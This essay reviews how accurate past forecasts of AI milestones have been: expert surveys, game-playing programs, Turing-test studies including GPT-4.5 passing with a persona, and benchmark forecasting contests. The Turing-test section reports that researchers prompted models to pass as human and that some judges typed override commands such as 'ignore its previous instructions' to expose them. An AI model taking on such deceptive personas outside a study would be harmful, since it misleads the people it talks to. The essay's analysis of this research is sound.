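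The evidence for that ruling was thin. In the comments on his post, Levermore says he played Scrabble with ChatGPT, which explained its moves well. He also asked it to imagine watching a program play *Montezuma's Revenge*, and it clearly described the imagined play. This didn't explain any move a program really made, but the survey required only an explanation that "feels concise and complete to a layman", and a fluent made-up explanation might well feel complete to one.

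Levermore also tried lengthening and shortening all the forecasts by a factor of 1.5. Either change made the score worse (about 0.26 for later dates and 0.29 for sooner ones), so he found no sign that the experts generally expected progress to be too slow or too fast. They had underestimated progress in text and code, and overestimated it in games and robotics.

Alexander published his own scoring that June. He gave each achievement a year, compared it with the median, and found six tasks early and six late. He called the accuracy "mind-boggling".

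This balance is less reassuring than it looks, because all six early tasks had a median date of 2026, and in June 2023 a task with that date could only be early or undecided. None of the tasks in his table whose median dates had already passed came early. A critic could use the same table to argue that the experts were too optimistic about every task they expected soon.

An optimist about AI could also object to how Alexander dated the achievements. He compared the year when AI did a task with the year when experts expected it to be *feasible*. Levermore had allowed a year for the difference, but Alexander didn't. If his achievement dates are moved a year earlier, essays, poker and the grouping of unfamiliar images also count as early. That makes nine early tasks, against five or six that AI still hadn't done.

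The two scorers agreed on every task except school essays, but they hadn't worked independently. Alexander had planned to mark speech transcription as unmet because he thought AI had to match the best human transcribers. Levermore pointed out that the survey's standard was "a typical human", and Alexander replied that he had misremembered.

### Atari games

The Atari task was to "outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge". The experts gave it a 10% chance of being feasible by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026. In March 2020 DeepMind published Agent57, a program that beat a human score on each of the 57 Atari games researchers use as a benchmark.

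Katja Grace, who led the survey, asked four questions to decide whether this was enough:

- **Did it beat professional game testers?** For at least 49 of the games, the human score came from professional testers. Grace thought the other scores probably met a similar standard.
- **Did it do so without game-specific knowledge?** It seemed to, on a reasonable interpretation of the phrase.
- **Did it, or could it, do this for all Atari games?** It played 57, and there are hundreds. Grace thought most respondents had meant either the benchmark or the games for one console, the Atari 2600, and guessed that a good lab could cover all of that console's games within a year.
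- **Was anything else wrong with the result?** Nothing that she knew of.

Grace concluded that the task was more likely than not feasible, six years before the median date.

Her answer about "all" games is the one most open to doubt. It relies on how the benchmark's creators chose the games. They started with 381 titles, kept the 123 that met some practical conditions, such as having a single-player mode, and drew 50 of those at random. A program that failed at 6% of the eligible games would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding at all 50 in a random draw. Success at all 50 would be strong evidence if the games had been new to the program's makers, but researchers had been developing methods on the same games for about eight years. Grace considered this and thought it unlikely that a different selection would have taken a lab more than a year longer.

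Levermore and Alexander both marked the task as unmet. Alexander's table describes it as beating "the best human Atari players", which is harder than the survey's task of beating professional testers, who needn't hold any records. Whether or not the paraphrase caused his verdict, a reader who checks Agent57 against it will reach a different answer from one who uses the survey's wording.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) agree with Grace in *Forecasting AI Progress*. In a related 2019 survey, they asked when tasks would be "achieved and made public", because that is easier to verify than feasibility. They counted Agent57 as a success even by this stricter standard.

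How early the program was depends on how the 2016 answers are combined. Grace and colleagues' published estimate works out to early 2025, which makes the program five years early. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the same answers by taking the median of the numbers that describe the shape of each respondent's probability curve, instead of averaging the curves. They got late 2033, which makes the program more than thirteen years early. The 2019 respondents, who answered five or six months before the announcement, said 2024.

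The finding that the experts did well depends on how a couple of borderline tasks are counted. Counting Atari as met would give Alexander seven early tasks instead of six, and would raise the experts' Brier score to 0.24. Levermore later accepted that a version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot could probably write the school essay, though it came out just after his cut-off date. Counting both tasks would raise the score to 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% for every task. Levermore's rounding exaggerates these increases, since the experts' real forecasts for the two tasks were somewhat above 10%.

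### Poker and StarCraft

The poker task was to "play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker", and the median forecast was three years, or mid-2019. In July 2019, Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University published Pluribus, a program that beat top professionals at six-player Texas hold'em, including a past winner of the World Series' main event. All of these scorers count Pluribus as meeting the milestone, very close to the median date.

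A strict reader could still object that the World Series includes several kinds of poker and that its main event seats nine or ten people at a table. The event also has many weak players, and professionals make money by exploiting their mistakes, which Pluribus wasn't designed to do. But luck matters so much in a single tournament that a decent amateur sometimes wins, so "well enough to win" could mean something much easier than beating professionals over thousands of hands.

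The StarCraft II milestone was to beat "the best human" players at least half the time, "given a video of the screen", in a game of building and commanding armies in real time. The median forecast was mid-2021. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top 0.15% of players on the European server, a group that still included roughly a thousand people, according to Zhang and colleagues.

Levermore first counted the milestone as met because AlphaStar beat professionals more than half the time. He reversed this after deciding that "the best" should mean the very best. AlphaStar had beaten the champion Serral in two games out of three, but Serral was playing under heavy restrictions. People also disagree about whether AlphaStar used video input. Zhang and colleagues say it did, while a commenter on Levermore's post says it didn't take in the pixels of the screen.

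The same commenter argued that AlphaStar could probably have beaten anyone if DeepMind hadn't limited how fast it could act. A win without that limit might satisfy the survey's wording, but the question lists long-term strategy among the game's difficulties, and a program that wins by clicking faster than any human can hasn't shown much long-term strategy.

### Nine tasks on two readings

Both scorers had to leave many tasks undecided in 2023. The median dates for 28 of the 32 tasks have now passed. The other four tasks are the two in mathematics, writing a bestselling novel and deciphering a newly discovered language. No full rescoring seems to have appeared since 2023, so "unconfirmed" in the table below means that there is no accepted demonstration, not that AI would fail. The medians come from the respondents who named the year by which they thought AI had an even chance of doing the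 task.

| Task, mostly in the survey's words | 2016 median | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker" | Mid-2019 | July 2019 | Unconfirmed at full tables in the real event |
| "Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players" | Mid-2020 | After June 2023 | Unconfirmed |
| "Beat the best human Starcraft 2 players at least 50% of the time", seeing only "a video of the screen" | Mid-2021 | 2019 | Unconfirmed against the very best, from pixels |
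| "Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" | Late 2021 | After June 2023 | Unconfirmed |
| "Write an essay for a high-school history class", one that "would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors" | Mid-2023 | Early 2023 | Unconfirmed if software that spots AI writing counts as a detector |
| "Write concise, efficient, human-readable Python code to implement simple algorithms like quicksort" | Mid-2026 | 2021 | Unconfirmed for a system that never trained on such code |
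| Read a passage aloud so that the recording "can't be distinguished from a voice actor, by an expert listener" | Mid-2026 | About 2022 | Unconfirmed for any passage and any expert |
| "Compose a song that is good enough to reach the US Top 40" | Mid-2026 | No agreed date | Unconfirmed for a song that charts |
| "Outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge" | Mid-2026 | March 2020 | Unconfirmed for every Atari game |

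Five of the nine milestones change from early to late: StarCraft, essays, Python, reading aloud and Atari. Poker changes from on time to late. Laundry and Angry Birds are late on both readings. The song can't be compared because it has no date on the loose reading.

Of the five, the Python milestone is the best evidence that AI met a weaker test than forecasters had in mind. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts objected that language models shouldn't count, because in the survey's wording the system "is given only" a description of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted by quicksort, a standard sorting method. OpenAI's Codex, which could write such code in 2021, had trained on public code that included quicksort. Levermore replied that "given" refers to what the system receives when it does the task, and that a limit on training would have been worded "trained only on".

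The grammar allows his reading, but the examples count against it. A system that has already seen quicksort written out many times doesn't need examples of lists being sorted by it. Whoever wrote the question seems to have wanted a system that could work out a method from examples and then write it as a program, whereas Codex could recall the answer. This weaker ability still mattered a great deal, since coding agents were a commercial success about four years later.

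The strict reading of the essay milestone counts AI detectors as plagiarism detectors, which respondents can hardly have meant. In 2016 a plagiarism detector looked for passages copied from existing texts, and few people had reason to want software that spots AI writing. The main doubt in early 2023 was whether AI essays would get high grades. In another comment thread on Levermore's post, someone had ChatGPT answer the survey's own sample question, on whaling and the industrial revolution, and showed the result to a history teacher. She gave it 5 out of 9, a strong pass for pupils aged 14 to 16 but not a high grade. She praised the grammar and structure, and wanted more critical analysis and historical detail. Levermore thought that GPT-4, released in March 2023, met the criteria, though he hadn't looked into it closely. If he is right, the essay milestone was met a few months early, unless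 essays must also get past AI detectors.

The loose date for reading aloud is the least certain. Zhang and colleagues wrote in June 2022 that AI might already be able to do this, but they knew of nobody who had tested it. Both scorers marked the milestone as unmet the next year. Playing recordings to a panel of voice directors could settle the matter cheaply.

The song milestone is hard to judge because it requires only a song "good enough to" chart, and such a song might never do so. Chart position also depends on marketing and on how listeners feel about music made by a machine. In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a song that "reaches the US Top 40", which is easy to check but makes the task depend on somebody promoting the song. They changed other tasks too, including the high-school essay, which became a ten-page essay for a college class. A later success at the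 new version would therefore be weak evidence about the 2016 forecast.

Angry Birds was among the milestones scored as late. The experts had expected AI to master the game, in which the player uses a catapult to knock down towers, sooner than almost anything else on the list. The organisers of the yearly Angry Birds competition suspected in 2021 that deep learning was badly suited to the game, though many people assume a big lab could master it easily because academic teams with little computing power have won most of the competitions. Levermore guessed that if the top labs had spent a year on Angry Birds and three other neglected tasks (laundry, Go with human practice, and learning Atari games in 20 minutes), they would have had a 40–50% chance of managing two of the four. If that guess is right, some of the tasks scored as late may have been feasible on time.

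The median forecast date for Python, reading aloud and Atari passed only about six months ago, so the experts have been too optimistic by about that much so far on the strict reading, but were too pessimistic by four to six years on the loose one.

### Forecasting what had already happened

Grace's team repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with 738 researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* explains that the team used the same wording and kept every task, including any that AI had already done. The new respondents predicted that AI would reach the poker milestone in 2027, eight years after Pluribus. They predicted 2025 for writing simple Python code and for grouping unfamiliar images, though Alexander dates both to 2021.

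Alexander counts nine tasks that were achieved earlier than the 2022 survey's median forecasts and none that came later. None could have been late yet, because he was writing in June 2023 and the earliest median was 2024. He also seems to have missed two early ones. His table for the 2016 survey lists speech transcription and making new video from a 3D model as achieved, but his table for the 2022 survey lists both as unmet. The respondents were still wrong to give future dates to things that had already happened.

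The respondents may not have known what AI could already do. A researcher who works on image recognition has no particular reason to follow poker programs, and because the survey assigned tasks at random, most people got questions outside their specialty. This explanation is weaker for Python, which many of them work in and which Codex had been writing for a year.

Another possibility is that respondents read the tasks more strictly than the scorers did. Someone who finds poker on a list of future achievements may assume it means something AI hasn't done yet, such as winning the actual tournament. Alexander checked this using five tasks that his judges ruled ChatGPT had met. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed. AI hadn't done these tasks when people answered, so they can't have looked like trick questions. Yet respondents put them four to ten years away, much like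 the other tasks.

That is good evidence against confusion over tasks already done, but respondents may still have read milestones strictly in general. One of the five was to answer "any" easily searched factual question better than an expert with internet access. ChatGPT in 2022 often made things up, so a respondent who took "any" literally had no reason to expect success within months.

Alexander's preferred explanation is that people habitually choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard but possible problem, and choose much the same number whenever someone asks. The medians support this explanation. In 2016, 15 of the 32 were exactly ten years. In 2022, 16 were exactly five years and six were exactly ten. The median for poker, which AI had already mastered, was also five years, the same as for laundry, Lego and telephone banking.

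Habit can't fully explain the forecasts, because they did change. Of the 15 tasks forecast to be ten years away in 2016, eight were forecast to be five years away in 2022, so their expected date moved only from 2026 to 2027. Across the whole list, the typical expected date moved back three years between the two surveys, half as much as if respondents had repeated their 2016 answers. But tasks that were about five years away in 2016 mostly stayed there or moved only a little closer. Many respondents seem to have been unwilling to go much below five years, which would lead them to give future dates for tasks that were already finished.

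Habit and ignorance probably both contributed, since people fall back on round numbers when they don't know the answer. A strict reading may also have contributed for poker and Python, where the wording lends itself to one. The organisers could separate the three explanations by first asking respondents whether AI had already done a task and what it would have to do to count.

If habit explains much of the 2022 result, the 2016 result is also less impressive. Alexander suspects that the first panel looked accurate because guesses of five to ten years happened to run out around the time language models became good. Habit would also limit what we can learn from these forecasts about which capabilities the respondents meant. Someone who writes "ten years" beside four tasks in the middle of a 12-minute questionnaire may never have decided whether "all Atari games" means 57 or several hundred.

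## Conversation tests

Respondents to the 2016 survey may never have decided what their milestones meant. Even Alan Turing, who by then had thought harder about the conversation test than anyone else, gave two forecast dates for it within two years that were about half a century apart.

### Turing's two forecasts

The earlier date comes from Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. It describes a game in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a hidden man and a hidden woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to cause a mistake. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the questioner would be wrong as often as before. He believed that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

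Turing's 70% figure was a forecast of how far programmers would have got by about 2000, and he never called it a pass mark. A questioner who guesses is right 50% of the time, and if the questioner is right 70% of the time, the machine still loses most games. Turing's question about the game sets a higher standard, because the machine would have to do as well as the man it replaces.

The later date comes from a BBC radio discussion in January 1952. The mathematician Max Newman brought up a contest with "no questions barred", and Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance, which means 2052 or later. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot quotes the script and calls it a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around the start of this century. She is right about the full test, though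 he did expect a machine to meet the 70% figure by then.

Turing probably had a weak test and a strong one in mind, each with its own date. His 1950 paper already contains a harder kind of questioning than five minutes of chat. He imagined an examiner pressing a machine about a sonnet it had written, asking whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", then trying "a winter's day". He thought a sceptic would have to take the machine seriously if its answers were as "satisfactory and sustained" as the ones he made up. The weak test is much easier to score, since his radio answer about the strong one gives neither a length nor a success rate. Turing may instead have only become more cautious by the time of the broadcast. Like his radio answer, the paper barred no questions, ruling out only practical demonstrations. According to IEEE Spectrum, a BBC producer who met him in 1950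 suspected that a poor reception for the paper was making him "excessively cautious".

### PARRY and Eugene Goostman

The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby built PARRY at Stanford University to imitate a man with paranoid delusions. In 1972 he and his colleagues had psychiatrists interview the program and real patients by teletype. They then sent transcripts to other psychiatrists and asked which "patient" was the machine. The readers were right about half the time, roughly what they would have scored by guessing.

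This test was very different from Turing's game, because the judges trying to identify the machine couldn't question it, and the interviewers who could were assessing how paranoid it seemed. Paranoia can also hide a machine's failure to understand, since a paranoid patient may well respond with suspicion to a question he hasn't understood, or go back to talking about his enemies.

Eugene Goostman was a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which similarly excused its bad English and gaps in its knowledge. In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that the chatbot had passed the Turing test, after ten of thirty judges took it for a person in five-minute typed conversations. The organisers had set the pass mark at 30% by subtracting Turing's 70% from 100%, so they treated his forecast of partial progress as the test itself.

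IEEE Spectrum denies that the program passed, and it didn't come close by the standard of Turing's original question. It narrowly satisfied his 1950 forecast, since the judges were right 67% of the time, but it would have failed to if it had fooled two fewer judges. Its disguise was within the rules, since Turing said in 1952 that the machine could use "all sorts of tricks" to seem more like a man.

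### The three-party test

In 2023 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a public online test in which each judge talked to one partner and decided whether it was human. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports that the best version of GPT-4 convinced judges that it was human in 49.7% of games, while real people convinced them in 66%. Their later study, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), returned to Turing's arrangement, in which a person and a machine compete in front of the same judge.

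Jones and Bergen published their full results in a journal in May 2026, in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. The 284 participants were psychology undergraduates and paid online workers, who took turns as judge and human competitor. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if judges did no better than chance at telling it from the person.

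They gave some of the models only a basic prompt, which told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human, and supplied the rules and some recent news. Others also got a persona, a shy 19-year-old who knows internet culture, uses slang and writes short replies. The oldest competitor was ELIZA, the rule-based chatbot from 1966. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human:

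| Machine | Undergraduates | Online workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 beat the real people it competed against nearly three times out of four when it was given the persona, but lost nearly two times out of three without it. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what that takes. A forecaster who wanted a machine with a person's understanding of conversation could fairly object that whoever wrote the persona had supplied part of that understanding.

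Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions of some kind, and that a developer could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt. They also point out that slang alone can't explain the result, because the machine has to seem more human than the real person it is compared with. But that person had no coaching, and the researchers allow that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play a shy teenager.

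Turing's 1950 figure was low enough that ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, nearly reached it. Among the online workers, judges chose ELIZA in 20 of 73 games, two wins short of the level he forecast for 2000. Some judges picked it because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect of an AI. An "average" questioner's expectations change as people get used to AI. Judges in 2000 had never used a polite chatbot, so they would have had less reason to make that mistake, and the same program might have scored differently.

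The judges could ask anything, but few used this freedom much. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing's examiner had done with the sonnet, in only 12%. The judges who did best typed something bizarre or tried a command, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. Those tactics were rare, and the people who thought of them may have been better judges anyway.

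### Longer conversations and better detectors

Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 online workers and a fixed 15 minutes, because five minutes may be too short to catch a good imitation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it. Judges picked GPT-5 with the persona as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa with the persona in 56%, and ELIZA in 17%. Both language models again passed by the researchers' rule.

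The extra time may still have helped the judges a little. Online workers judging the same LLaMa model with a persona were right 35% of the time after five minutes and 44% after fifteen. That difference could be chance, and both figures are worse than guessing. Other work gives clearer evidence in favour of longer tests. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) cites an experiment by Temtsin and colleagues in which longer conversations made judges more accurate. It also cites a small WhatsApp study in which people identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten conversations lasting about seven minutes.

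Better judges could have identified the machines in the five-minute games more often. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges 557 pairs of transcripts from those games and had them identify which conversation in each pair was with a person. The human judges had been right on 55% of these pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 78%, and GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting AI writing, was right on 89% when it saw only the witnesses' messages. Personas misled the human judges most, with accuracy of 69% against models without a persona and 40% against models with one. GPTZero did about equally well on both.

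The transcripts therefore contained plenty of clues that people missed, and the models were indistinguishable from humans only to ordinary people in a short chat. But the questioner is human under Turing's rules, so this can't undo a pass. GPTZero also isn't obviously a deeper judge than people are, as it got only 59% of the ELIZA pairs right, while Claude got all of them. Hager and colleagues warn that the best AI judges are newer than the models they were judging and may have seen those models' writing in training. They found no simple tendency for longer conversations to be easier to judge, though they had few very long ones.

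### Early by one forecast and late by the other

Scoring the 1952 forecast requires some interpretation. On a loose reading, a machine meets it by doing as well as a person when the judge may ask anything. On a strict reading, the machine must do as well as a person against a judge who questions it persistently and well.

| Test | Judges and pass rule | Against the 1950 forecast (about 2000) | Against the 1952 forecast (2052 or later) |
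|---|---|---|---|
| PARRY, 1972 | Psychiatrists reading transcripts, with no pass mark | 28 years early if readers count as questioners, otherwise not a valid test | Unmet |
| Eugene Goostman, 2014 | 30 judges with five minutes each; the program had to fool 30% | Met, 14 years late | Unmet |
| GPT-4.5 with persona, 2025 | Students and online workers with five minutes; they had to do no better than chance | Met easily, 25 years after the date | At least 27 years early on the loose reading, undecided on the strict one |

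Turing's best-known forecast about the conversation test came true late, although people often list the test among the milestones that AI reached early. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa reached the level he predicted in 1950 only in 2025. They did so even without a persona, if one combines the two groups of judges, but GPT-4o did not.

Read literally, the 1950 forecast arguably still hasn't come true. Turing specified a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion, which by his definition means a billion binary digits, or 125 megabytes. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. At the usual 16 binary digits each, they take up about 6,500 times as much space. This doesn't matter to the question of whether machines can converse, but it means Turing was much too optimistic about how small a program could do it.

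The same paragraph of Turing's paper predicts that by the end of the century people will be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". That forecast has clearly failed so far, even though machines now do far better at the imitation game than he expected for 2000.

### A machine that looks up its replies

One philosophical objection to the test applies even when the judges are careful. In his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could fit into the time allowed. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with everything typed so far and sends the next line. The machine would converse as well as the people who wrote its lines, but Block thought it would be about as intelligent as a toaster. If he was right, intelligence requires more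 than the ability to give sensible answers.

The main reply is that nobody could build the machine. Turing and Newman had considered something like it in 1952, and IEEE Spectrum quotes their estimate that such a search might take "thousands of millions of years". The number of possible conversations grows very quickly with each turn. Suppose a judge has just 1,000 possible things to say each time. A typical conversation in the five-minute games had eight messages, four of them from the judge, so the table would need 1,000⁴, or a trillion, final replies. At 100 letters each, those would fit on a handful of large hard disks, if anyone could write them. In the 15-minute games the judge typically sent 11 messages, so the table would need a number of final replies equal to 1 followed by 33 zeros, which no computer could hold.

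Block knew that his machine was impossible in practice, but he was attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and one imaginable exception is enough to refute a definition. The exception is a much weaker objection to treating a pass as evidence of intelligence. The strength of that evidence depends on how often unintelligent machines would pass, and a machine that can't exist doesn't change how often that happens. Turing seems to have been closer to treating a pass as evidence, since he told his radio audience that he didn't want to give a definition of thinking.

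Block's argument is a poor reason to dismiss the language models, because LLaMa has far too few parameters to hold a separate reply for every 15-minute conversation. It must be composing replies to remarks it has never seen. But ELIZA and Goostman had some success with simpler tricks than a complete table of replies. A longer test also makes those tricks harder to keep up, because a judge has time to notice evasions and come back to them.

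### The two-hour bet

The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on a longer Turing test more than twenty years before any language model passed a short one. Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass the longer test by the end of 2029, and Kapor bet that none would. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice.

Their rules, in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), call for three human judges, three human competitors and one computer. Each judge interviews all four by text for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews in a single trial. Both the people and the computer may invent their life stories. Each judge then says whether each of the four is a human or a machine, and ranks them from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer has to meet two conditions:

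- at least two of the three judges call it human
- its median rank is at least as high as the median ranks of two or more of the human competitors.

Even a computer that imitated a person perfectly would often fail the second condition. Each judge could only rank the four at random and call the lowest one the machine. Half the time, the computer's median rank would be 3 or 4, and it would always pass. With a median rank of 2, it would pass only occasionally, because of ties. Altogether it would pass in 36 cases out of 64, or about 56% of trials. The rules require at least three trials in a session but don't state how many the computer must pass. If it had to pass all three, a perfect imitation would succeed only about 18% of the time. A computer can do better than that only if judges find it *more* human than people, as they did GPT-4.5.

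Under the bet's rules, a computer that judges can't reliably tell from a human has shown "human-level intelligence", and the two men may change the procedure if it turns out not to test for that. Kurzweil seems to have taken this purpose seriously. When Goostman's supporters announced a pass in 2014, he could have claimed victory fifteen years ahead of his deadline. Instead he published a transcript to show how poor the program was, and *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he expected a long period of dubious claims. He probably wasn't protecting human pride, since he was betting that a machine would pass.

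The bet was still open in December 2026, and no official test session was on record. Kurzweil had stood by 2029 in an interview with Science Friday, although he noted that most people now expected an earlier date. Barnett (2020) used the rules of this bet for the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. In October 2025, 525 forecasters put the chance at 85%. They had already seen the five-minute result and evidently thought that a two-hour test would be only a little harder.

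### Which demands came first

After the 2025 result, several people asked for a harder test. A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, wanted people to wait until AI had passed under stricter conditions before calling it a pass. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* calls for longer conversations, and for voice and video as well as text.

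The demand for more time is old. Turing wanted sustained answers in 1950, and Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on two hours in 2002, when no chatbot was close to passing. So people didn't invent the requirement to avoid giving language models credit, and a five-minute pass is weaker than what at least some forecasters meant. This history doesn't prove that a particular critic in 2025 had wanted two hours all along.

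Expert judges have a weaker claim to be part of the original test. Turing's 1950 forecast is about an "average" questioner, and he preferred judges who weren't experts on machines. Still, the demand for expert judges predates the language models' success. In July 2022 Metaculus opened a question on a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, for which the median forecast in October 2025 was May 2029 (Metaculus 2022). Ordinary judges missed so much that a skilled judge might well identify the current personas as machines. For the same reason, the personas might well fail the Turing test in Metaculus's question on weakly general AI, a test modelled on the Loebner Prize's silver medal.

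Adding voice and video would make a conversation test harder to pass. Turing had the players type so that their voices wouldn't give them away, and he saw no point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh. A test with video may be useful for studying fraud, but a machine that fails it could still have everything Turing was trying to measure.

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposes replacing tests of imitation with a "Turing-AGI Test" of skilled work. A judge sets several days of tasks for either a computer or a skilled professional. Both would have a web browser, video calls and other ordinary software. For example, the judge might train them as call-centre operators, then give them feedback as they take calls. The computer passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

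Ng kept the part of Turing's test that he thinks benchmarks lack, a judge who can try anything without advance notice. He dropped the deception because fooling people isn't most developers' goal, and because contests had rewarded programs for faking typing errors. He also says it would be good if every current system failed, since that would deflate some of the hype about artificial general intelligence. He published the test before any system had taken it and calls it a new test, so he isn't rescoring an old forecast, even if he sounds like someone looking for a test that AI can't pass.

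CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes an article in *Science* that objects to judging AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a person. That objection would apply to Ng's test too, since it measures whether AI can match a person. His proposal also doesn't specify how many jobs a computer would have to do. He defines artificial general intelligence as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and a week of good work in a call centre would be a small sample of those tasks.

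## Benchmark scores and the work they stand for

A forecast of a benchmark score is less open to interpretation than a forecast about conversation or skilled work. If forecasters predict a top AI score of 57% on a set of exam questions by June 2022 and the best system scores higher by then, the milestone is early even if the questions measure very little. People who discount such results are objecting to what others infer from them, usually that AI can now do the work the test resembles.

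### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his group opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Contestants predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from mathematics competitions. Another, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. The other two test whether AI can recognise actions in video clips and objects in pictures subtly altered to mislead it.

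| Benchmark | Forecast for June 30, 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Video clips | 73.0% | Somewhat higher than forecast |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | Somewhat lower than forecast |

The best score on the MATH benchmark was about 7% when the forecasting contest opened, and forecasters expected it to reach 52% in 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much progress. The best score came within two points of 52% in the first year.

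The timing exaggerates the error for 2022, because Google published the 50.3% result on the day the forecasts came due. Hypermind's website also limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express on some questions. But Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a team with a good record that faced no such limit. The team had estimated only about a one-in-four chance of a score that high by 2026.

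A sceptic about benchmarks would care most about the result on the altered pictures, because they test whether an ability survives small changes in conditions. It was also the only score below its forecast. But the shortfall was modest, and one benchmark out of four is weak evidence that AI's scores were rising faster than its reliability.

Some forecasters did much better the next year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result came in slightly below his median, and the MMLU result somewhat above it. Hypermind's forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU.

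Even a percentage score can be read loosely or strictly. The best score on the MATH benchmark by the end of June 2023 was 69.6%. Weeks later, researchers reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Commenters disagreed about whether the higher score would count, because one Metaculus question about the benchmark had ruled out calculators and another apparently hadn't. One of the people who had collected the benchmark's human scores argued that it shouldn't count, because many competition problems become easy if a program can try a thousand possible answers.

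### The 2022 tournament

A tournament in 2022 put similar questions to 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the scores AI went on to achieve:

| Benchmark | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

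Both groups thought an olympiad gold by mid-2025 even less likely.

Suppose these are the chances of a score at least as high as the real one. The chance of all three results happening can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, which was 7.2% for the superforecasters and 21.4% for the experts. If the results were independent, the chance of all three would be about 1 in 740 for the superforecasters and 1 in 43 for the experts, but they weren't independent, because the same improvements in language models raised all three scores. The results were therefore a mild surprise to the experts and a big one to the superforecasters.

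The superforecasters may have erred partly because they weren't following the field. In the tournament's first round, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. Google published its 50.3% result at about the time they were answering.

The forecasters in the same tournament weren't cautious about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost far less by 2024 than it did. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the price was $7.50. Both groups also expected that machines would remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did.

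The AI questions were about test scores, while the climate questions were about prices and tonnes. AI and green hydrogen also differ in many other ways, so these results are only limited evidence that forecasters underestimate progress on tests and overestimate progress in practice. If they do, weak tests could explain why AI milestones arrive early. A better check would be to ask the same people about AI's test scores and its practical results.

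### Revenue beat its forecast too

The 2025 survey did this. Its organisers published a mid-year account, AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), and Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the results:

| Question | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
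| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

Most of the benchmark forecasts were close, but the revenue forecast was too low by nearly half. If AI beat forecasts only on tests, the benchmark forecasts should have been too low and the revenue forecast close.

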